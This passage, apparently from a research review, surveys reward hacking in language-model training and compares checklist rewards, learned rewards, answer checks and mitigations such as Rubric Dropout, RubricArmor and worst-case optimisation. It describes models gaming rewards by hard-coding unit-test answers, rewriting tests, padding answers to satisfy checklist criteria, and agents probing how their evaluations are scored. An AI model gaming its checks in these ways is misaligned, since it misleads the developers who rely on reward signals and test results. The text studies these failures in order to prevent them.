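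DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for these tasks partly because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and partly because retraining them takes a lot of computing power. The simple checks kept working through 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek also wanted good writing and safe, helpful conversation, which no program can check. It trained one reward model for helpfulness, on 66,000 pairs of answers, and another for safety. It used these models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

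Those 400 steps seem to have helped. During the final stage, R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME accuracy hardly changed. However, DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's grading instructions to create the training pairs for the helpfulness reward, so the test is close to what the training optimised.

The tasks were different, so the contrast between 10,400 steps and 400 doesn't show that simple rules are more robust. A correct final answer is most of what a person wants from a competition problem, and the main way to get one is to solve the problem, so the manipulation cost, in the Kenyan experiment's terms, is very high. A simple rule for good writing, such as a count of long words, would be just as easy to understand but would fail immediately.

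The answer check also did not measure readability. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, since neither problem lowered the reward. DeepSeek later added a third term to the reward, the share of words in the target language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced accuracy.

### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Code is harder to check than a numerical answer. A *unit test* runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts any list, and the tests contain three lists. A program that checks for those three lists and prints stored answers will pass, although it can't sort any others. If the model can also edit files, it may be able to change the tests.

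In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list rewriting tests among the exploits open to AI agents. They also point out that a check on the final answer gives the same reward to sound reasoning and to a guess with an invented explanation. More generally, they argue that any reward compresses what people want into a few numbers, and that a policy gains by finding different behaviours that receive the same number. This applies to unit tests as much as to learned rewards, although a failed test is at least good evidence that something is wrong.

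Better tests make cheating harder. DeepSeek instructed a language model to produce test inputs that were varied, adversarial and large enough to make slow programs time out. A program that relies on stored answers is unlikely to pass tests like these if they aren't available in advance.

That protection weakens if a model can find out how its work will be graded. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had tried to learn how the evaluation was scored. Gao and colleagues' curves leave out adversarial behaviour, so they may not describe such agents well.

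### Why errors about the best answers matter most

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that over-optimization comes mainly from a reward's mistakes about the very best answers. They start with a policy whose answers have true quality spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The reward may rank these answers incorrectly, but its scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1. Let g(u) be the true quality of answers with reward score u.

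Training with a KL penalty of strength τ multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(u/τ), where a smaller τ means more pressure. The average true quality is then

∫₀¹ g(u) e^(u/τ) du ÷ ∫₀¹ e^(u/τ) du

The exponential gives most of the weight to answers with high scores. When τ is 0.2, an answer that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0. A bad reward moves the policy as far from the starting model as a good one does, because the distance depends only on τ.

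The formula gives these values for three rewards, where 0.5 is the quality before training:

| Reward | Weak pressure (τ = 1) | Moderate (τ = 0.2) | Strong (τ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Worst half in reverse order | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Best half in reverse order | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The three rewards look almost the same under weak pressure, so an early check would not reveal which one is faulty. Under strong pressure, reversing the best half removes nearly all of the gain, but reversing the worst half does no harm.

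The theory predicts a collapse in quality only when the reward misjudges a large share of the good answers. If the reward reverses only the top 10% of answers, quality still approaches 0.9 under strong pressure. The theory also assumes that answers of equal quality always get equal scores, so it excludes much of what happens with checklists, where a padded answer can outscore a concise one of the same quality.

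### Refining a checklist

To get checklists that are accurate about the best answers, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a first draft from the question alone. They then showed the model two strong answers and asked it to revise the checklist to tell them apart. In the fullest version of the method, they repeated this revision four times, each time using the two highest-scoring answers from a pool written by 16 leading models.

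One question describes a girl with eye pain, chills and double vision, who probably has a blood clot behind the eye. Two answers each scored 18 out of 20 on the first checklist. The revised checklist also gave points for an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer mentioned the scan, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with little training in conversation, on 5,000 medical questions. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, and the reward was the sum of points. For comparison, they trained other copies against learned reward models with 8 billion parameters, which had learned from GPT-4.1's choices between answers. GPT-4.1 then compared each policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model:

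| Reward | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| Learned, from the starting model's own answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Learned, from a stronger model's answers | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Learned, from both | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| First checklist | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Checklist refined with one pair of strong answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Checklist refined with four varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

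The first checklist produced fewer wins than any of the learned rewards, but did about as well as the best of them on HealthBench. Checklists pulled ahead only after refinement. So the items on a checklist matter much more than the format, which adds little by itself.

The comparison also gave the refined checklists some advantages. They drew on answers from 16 leading models, while the learned rewards used answers from only one stronger model. GPT-4.1-mini applied the checklists to every answer during training, whereas the learned rewards used an 8-billion-parameter network. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that learned rewards can become much better with millions of examples, which are hard to collect in medicine.

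In longer runs, policies trained on the first checklist, or on one refined with a single pair, improved early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the fully refined checklists declined much later. These runs are the paper's evidence that checklists can reduce over-optimization, but they compare checklists only with other checklists, so they don't show that a learned reward would have failed sooner.

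Refinement made the checklists more accurate about good answers, but still not very accurate. On pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, the first checklist agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, counting ties as wrong, and the fully refined one agreed 47.9% of the time. A version refined with four less varied pairs reached 49.2% but produced a weaker policy, so accuracy on the best answers is only part of the explanation.

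### Why other checklist experiments went worse

Zhang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Mahmoud and colleagues and of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where training on medical checklists made answers worse by measures that did not use the checklist. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | *Chasing the Tail* | Mahmoud and colleagues | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* |
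|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Barely trained in conversation | Already trained to answer users | Finished chat model |
| Checklist | Refined on pairs of strong answers | RubricHub collection | RubricHub collection |
| Judge in training | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B | Doubao-mini |
| Answers scored in training | About 160,000 | About 1 million | About 154,000 |

The starting model probably explains much of the difference in results. Qwen3-8B-Base won only 10.8% of comparisons before training, so almost any sensible reward would have improved it. Even after training on the best checklists, it lost to Qwen3-8B about two-thirds of the time. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used Qwen3-8B as one of its starting models, and that model had much more quality to lose. A checklist that helps a weak model reach a decent standard could damage a model that is already above it.

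Checklist quality matters too, since the first checklists in *Chasing the Tail* led to a rapid decline when training continued. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger judge reduces exploitation, but the judge's effect is harder to assess because nobody has trained on the same checklists with both GPT-4.1-mini and Doubao-mini.

Length of training can't fully explain the differences, because the main runs in *Chasing the Tail* and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scored about the same number of answers, with opposite results. It may help explain why the results in *Chasing the Tail* differ from those of Mahmoud and colleagues, who scored about six times as many answers. But their policy's HealthBench scores also rose at first, even with the weak judge, so the HealthBench gains in *Chasing the Tail* don't rule out the kind of harm that Mahmoud and colleagues found by other measures.

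### What the experiments hold fixed

| Comparison | Kept the same | Also different |
|---|---|---|
| Small and large learned rewards (Gao and colleagues) | Policy, training data, gold model | Nothing, but neither reward is readable |
| Safety rules and human rankings (Mu and colleagues) | Safety questions, training method | Example answers used before reinforcement learning, source of the judgements |
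| Answer checks and learned rewards (*DeepSeek-R1*) | Very little | Tasks, length of training |
| Checklists and learned rewards (*Chasing the Tail*) | Policy, questions, training settings | Size of the judge, answers used to build the reward |

Only Gao and colleagues varied a single factor, model size, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of being able to read the reward.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to such a test. It kept the checklist and the judge the same and changed how the judge's verdicts became a number. Anyone can recompute a sum of points from the list of verdicts, but not a single overall score from the judge. Yet the policy trained on the overall score gave more appropriate answers than the one trained on the sum, and Gunjal and colleagues' best version also used an overall score. In both cases the reward that was harder to check worked better,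 though people could still read the checklist.

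## Changes to checklist rewards that reduce gaming

The two repairs already discussed are giving credit only for complete groups of criteria and stopping training when access to the checklist makes the least difference to what the policy writes. Researchers have also tried scoring each step on a random part of the checklist, attacking the checklist before training, training against the worst plausible reward, and adding criteria as new faults appear. Most of these help somewhat, at least with small models. Some would work equally well on a reward that people can't read.

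### Scoring on random criteria

*Rubric Dropout* changes one line of the reward calculation. At each training step it removes a random share f of the question's criteria, always keeping at least three, and computes

reward = (m₁w₁c₁ + … + mₖwₖcₖ) / (m₁w₁ + … + mₖwₖ)

The weights w and verdicts c are the same as in the ordinary checklist reward, and m is 1 if the criterion is kept and 0 if it is dropped. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same criteria at that step, so the comparison between them is fair. The next step uses a new random selection of criteria.

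Randomly removing criteria might reduce exploitation by making the reward for satisfying a single criterion noisier. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points because a tidy summary satisfies one criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If every criterion has an independent 50% chance of removal, both leads shrink to 2 points on average, but the first vanishes half the time and the second only one time in 16. The variance of a lead is f(1 − f) times the sum of its squared parts, where f is the chance of removal, which gives 4 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The extra noise should slow learning of the one-criterion trick. *Rubric Dropout* offers this as an intuition, not an established mechanism, and the caution seems right because the trick still raises the reward on average.

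The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs at least 20 times as much, graded the same answers to questions from outside the training set. The sign of gaming is that Sonnet's score falls while GPT-4o-mini's keeps rising. In ordinary training on medicine, the 8B model's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points.

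These are the results for the 8B model. Except for the peak, they are averages over steps 400 to 600:

| | Medicine, all criteria | Medicine, half removed | Science, all criteria | Science, half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak score, stronger judge | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Later score, stronger judge | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Gap between the judges | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
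| Training reward | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

Removing criteria barely reduced training reward. It mostly slowed the decline after the peak but did not prevent it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 in ordinary training. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none (27.7 against 28.2 in medicine), probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good.

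The researchers ran every version only once, except with the 4B medical model. Removing half the criteria raised that model's later score from 23.2 to 26.2 in one run, but a second run reached only 23.1. The medical gains are all 3 points or less, so they could be due to chance. The science gains are more convincing because they appear at all three model sizes and reach 7 points.

A policy can also keep exploiting a removed criterion through a near-duplicate. One medical checklist has three criteria about the age after which a childhood elbow injury becomes rare. If each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit, so the three elbow criteria would disappear together about half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary removal in all six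 combinations of subject and model size, although the 2.8 comes from a comparison with the weaker of the two 4B medical runs.

The method assumes that checklists are long and their criteria overlap a lot (the medical checklists average about 30 criteria). Random removal looks risky for a criterion that must always hold, such as telling someone to call an ambulance. *Rubric Dropout* suggests exempting such criteria but did not test this. A better judge isn't needed to use the method, but is needed to measure its effect. The test questions had their own checklists. Like Mahmoud and colleagues' HealthBench scores, the results can therefore reveal the judge's mistakes but could miss harm that checklists don't measure.

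### Attacking the checklist before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for ways to game a checklist before any policy trains on it, much as the Kenyan researchers fitted their rule to the gaming they expected. Their method, RubricArmor, works like this:

1. A language model writes a checklist from the question alone.
2. An attacker model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion while failing the task, and names the fault.
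3. A judge marks the answer. The attack counts only if it gets full marks.
4. A quality judge, which doesn't see the checklist, decides whether the fault is real and serious.
5. A repair model makes the smallest change to the checklist that would catch the fault.
6. The judge marks the answer again. The change stands only if the answer now loses marks and a reviewer model confirms that the other valid criteria are intact.

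Steps 2 to 6 repeat for up to seven rounds, with a record of earlier attacks, and stop after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The answer gets full marks on a checklist that covers only the capital, so the repair adds a check on the other facts.

The researchers first tested how often each kind of checklist picked the better of two answers, averaged over nine test sets:

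| Checklist | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First draft | 70.1% |
| Refined on strong answers, as in *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% |
| Repaired from descriptions of possible faults, without an actual answer | 71.7% |
| Repaired using answers that were not deliberately bad | 72.8% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

The attacker has to write a bad answer, not just speculate about one. The checklists hardly grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one group of tests), which suggests that the criteria themselves improved.

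The gains from training on these checklists were smaller. When three small models were trained on 2,000 everyday questions, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Qwen3-4B scored 35.3 on HealthBench's hard questions before training, 36.0 after training on the first-draft checklists and 37.9 after training on the repaired ones. The test criteria weren't used in training. However, GPT-4.1 graded the tests and GPT-4.1-mini was the judge in training, so the two may share mistakes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also didn't track whether policies exploited the repaired checklists less, and they call their evidence on that point indirect.

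Accuracy levelled off after a few rounds, and the rounds stopped early for more than half of the questions. The researchers describe this as convergence, but it shows only that this attacker had run out of successful attacks. The policy then wrote 24 answers to each question during training, which gave it many chances to find attacks that the attacker had missed. One model also played every role except the judge that marks the answers, so a fault that this model can't recognise could get past the attacker, the quality judge and the reviewer. The researchers accept that the quality judge's errors can end up in the checklist.

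### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the assumption that nobody knows the true reward. They assume only that it has a correlation of r with the proxy on the behaviour of some existing policy, called the reference policy. They then train for the worst reward that fits this description:

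max over π of ( min over R in 𝓡(r) of E_π[R] )

Here π is the new policy, E_π[R] is its average reward, and 𝓡(r) is the set of all rewards whose correlation with the proxy P is r. P and every R have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's behaviour, so its average score is always 0.

Every reward in the set has the form rP + √(1 − r²)Z, where Z is uncorrelated with P. The worst Z penalises whatever the new policy does more often than the reference policy, except for the part of the change that P already explains. This leads to a formula for the inner minimum:

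worst-case reward = r·E_π[P] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E_π[P]²)

where χ² measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. Suppose r is 0.6 and two policies both raise the proxy to 1. One has a χ² of 1.25, so its worst-case reward is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.2. The other has changed much more of its behaviour to get the same proxy score, with a χ² of 5. Its worst-case reward is 0.6 − 0.8 × 2, or −1.0, so it could be worse than the reference policy.

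The set 𝓡(r) includes some strange rewards, and guarding against all of them can make a policy too cautious. A second version of the method therefore assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …, with unknown, non-negative weights. In a traffic simulation, the features are speed, smooth acceleration and the distance between cars. For any policy, one can then calculate the weights under which it performs worst and see which features it does poorly on.

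The researchers compared both versions with ORPO, an earlier method that penalises all movement away from the reference policy. Training never used the true reward, so it serves as a held-out measure:

| | ORPO | General version | Feature version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: true reward | 16.9 | 12.7 | 16.5 |
| Traffic: worst weights on the proxy's features | −0.69 | −0.06 | 0.20 |
| Pandemic: true reward | −1.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
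| Pandemic: worst weights on the proxy's features | −2.41 | −1.11 | 0.65 |

In the pandemic simulation, ORPO ended up worse than the reference policy and both new versions ended up better. Protection against the worst case can lower the true reward, as the general version did in traffic. It did so again in a language model test, where a small reward model was the proxy and a much larger one supplied the true reward. The general version scored 5.4 and ORPO scored 8.3, although the general version's worst case was better (−0.10 against −1.84). The test did not include the feature version because the reward there is a single number with no separate features.

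The weights show where a policy would lose most if priorities changed, which may not be where the proxy is wrong. For the general version's traffic policy, the worst reward put a weight of 0.96 on the distance between cars and almost nothing on the other two features, so a designer would look at that distance first. But the fault was that the proxy rewarded speed where the true reward counted commuting time.

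They also can't identify a feature that nobody has listed. The pandemic proxy left out political cost. When the researchers added it to the list for testing, it got a weight of 0.95 in the worst reward for ORPO's policy, a correct warning. In the same test, the feature version's worst case fell from 0.65 to −0.17 because it had been trained without that feature.

The method also depends on a good choice of r. In a game about watering tomatoes, the reference policy earned 6.0. The general version earned 8.2 when r was 0.4. It earned only 0.1 when r was 0.1, and 0.4 when r was 0.9. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest estimating r from a sample of cases with known true rewards, which for medical advice would probably mean paying doctors to rate answers.

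A sum of checklist points is also a weighted sum of features, so the feature version could in principle apply to rubrics. The researchers didn't try this. It would treat the judge's verdicts as accurate, which they aren't when the judge is weak.

### Adding criteria as faults appear

A checklist written in advance can't list every bad behavior a policy will learn. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) gives the example of a policy that may learn to call its own advice highly relevant, and the judge may then score the advice as relevant. At each training step, the paper's method compares eight pairs of answers to the same question. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy, and the other comes from the starting model or the policy one step earlier. A language model lists differences that the checklist doesn't cover and turns them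 into new weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the original checklist for that step.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on checklists that people had written. In this table, the new criteria come from comparisons with the previous step's policy:

| Test | Before training | Fixed checklists | New criteria at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out checklists, general questions | 55.4 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
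| Held-out checklists, expert questions | 33.6 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |

People wrote the held-out checklists too, and a model from a different company did the grading. The improvement on these checklists is real but modest. The gain on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, is much larger, but most of it disappears after adjusting for length. Adding the same general requirements to every checklist helped less than adding criteria based on the policy's own answers.

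Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in the direction of a training step is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. Each correct addition therefore lowers the maximum possible error. The proof doesn't cover mistaken additions, and the researchers don't claim that the process will find every missing criterion. If both answers in a pair have the same fault, comparing them doesn't reveal it, which seems a particular risk when the second answer comes from a policy only one step older.

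*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces criteria instead of adding them. A criterion on which every sampled answer gets full marks has no effect on training at that step, so the method swaps some of these criteria for checks on differences that remain between the answers. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts and graded it on twelve fixed measures, averaged over four runs. The model scored 72.0 when trained with fixed checklists, 74.0 with replacement criteria that rewarded a good quality, and 75.8 with replacement criteria that penalised a fault seen in the current answers. GPT-5.4 both wrote the revisions and graded the test, which may have helped the revised versions, but people who compared the scripts blind also preferred the version that targeted faults.

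Revising a checklist can also lower scores. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier revision methods, and each scored about a point below the fixed checklists it started from. They suggest that those methods removed criteria that were still useful. *MetaRubric* changes the weights as well as the wording, shifting weight after each stage of training towards the groups of criteria that the policy fails most often. Whether reweighting helps may depend on how one chooses the criteria to emphasise. In *Rubric Dropout*'s medical tests, giving more weight to criteria on which answers differed most lowered the later score from 28.2 to 27.0, though in only one run.

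### Does revision converge?

None of these methods seems to arrive at a final checklist. In Tian and colleagues' runs, the policy kept reaching full marks on the existing criteria, so there were always criteria to replace. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the checklist writer along with the policy and reports that the number of criteria doesn't grow steadily. Its criteria became more specific, with the share that only named a topic falling from 20.9% to 9.9%, but a specific criterion can still be easy to game.

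There is some evidence that revising a checklist does more than replace one fault with another. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, the policies mostly kept meeting requirements that had been removed from their checklists, and their scores on the fixed measures rose. This might not hold in a longer run, since policies lose no reward for violating a removed requirement. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), which revises the software around an AI agent rather than training a model, has a sensible safeguard that sets a criterion aside when the fault disappears and restores it if the fault returns.

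A model that learns to write checklist criteria can drift toward irrelevant ones. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a checklist writer for criteria that separate the policy's answers. On its own, this reward could favour a criterion such as whether an answer uses headings. *EvoRubrics* therefore also rewards similarity to an expert checklist, and tests whether revising an answer with the new criteria improves its score on the expert checklist. The paper reports better results than with fixed checklists, and some gains even without the expert checklists. But the same model judged both training and testing, so the policies may have learned to exploit that judge.

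A record of individual faults would settle the question. It would need to show when each fault appeared, whether the new criterion removed it, and what the policy did next. Published results mostly report average scores, which can rise even if each repair creates a smaller fault elsewhere.

### Which repairs need a readable reward?

Randomly removing criteria requires a reward made of separate parts, but nobody has to understand the parts. A developer could do much the same by using a random subset of several opaque reward models at each step. Block Dropout uses the wording of the criteria only to compute how similar they are. The general version of worst-case training doesn't need readable features either, and the researchers ran it on an opaque reward model.

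Readable text matters more when the repair is to add a missing requirement. RubricArmor's repair model can detect that a checklist has no item about other facts, and its reviewer can see exactly what changed. Developers can also use examples of bad answers to fix an opaque reward model, as *HARVE* did by removing a direction from the model's weights, but they have to run tests to find out what else the change affected. None of these studies repaired both kinds of reward using the same bad answers, so it is unclear how much the readable text helps.

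Language models do nearly all of the reading in RubricArmor and in the methods that revise checklists during training. The feature version of worst-case training is the only one of these changes that produces something mainly for people to read. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest that designers could use the weights to correct a proxy, but they have not yet tested this.
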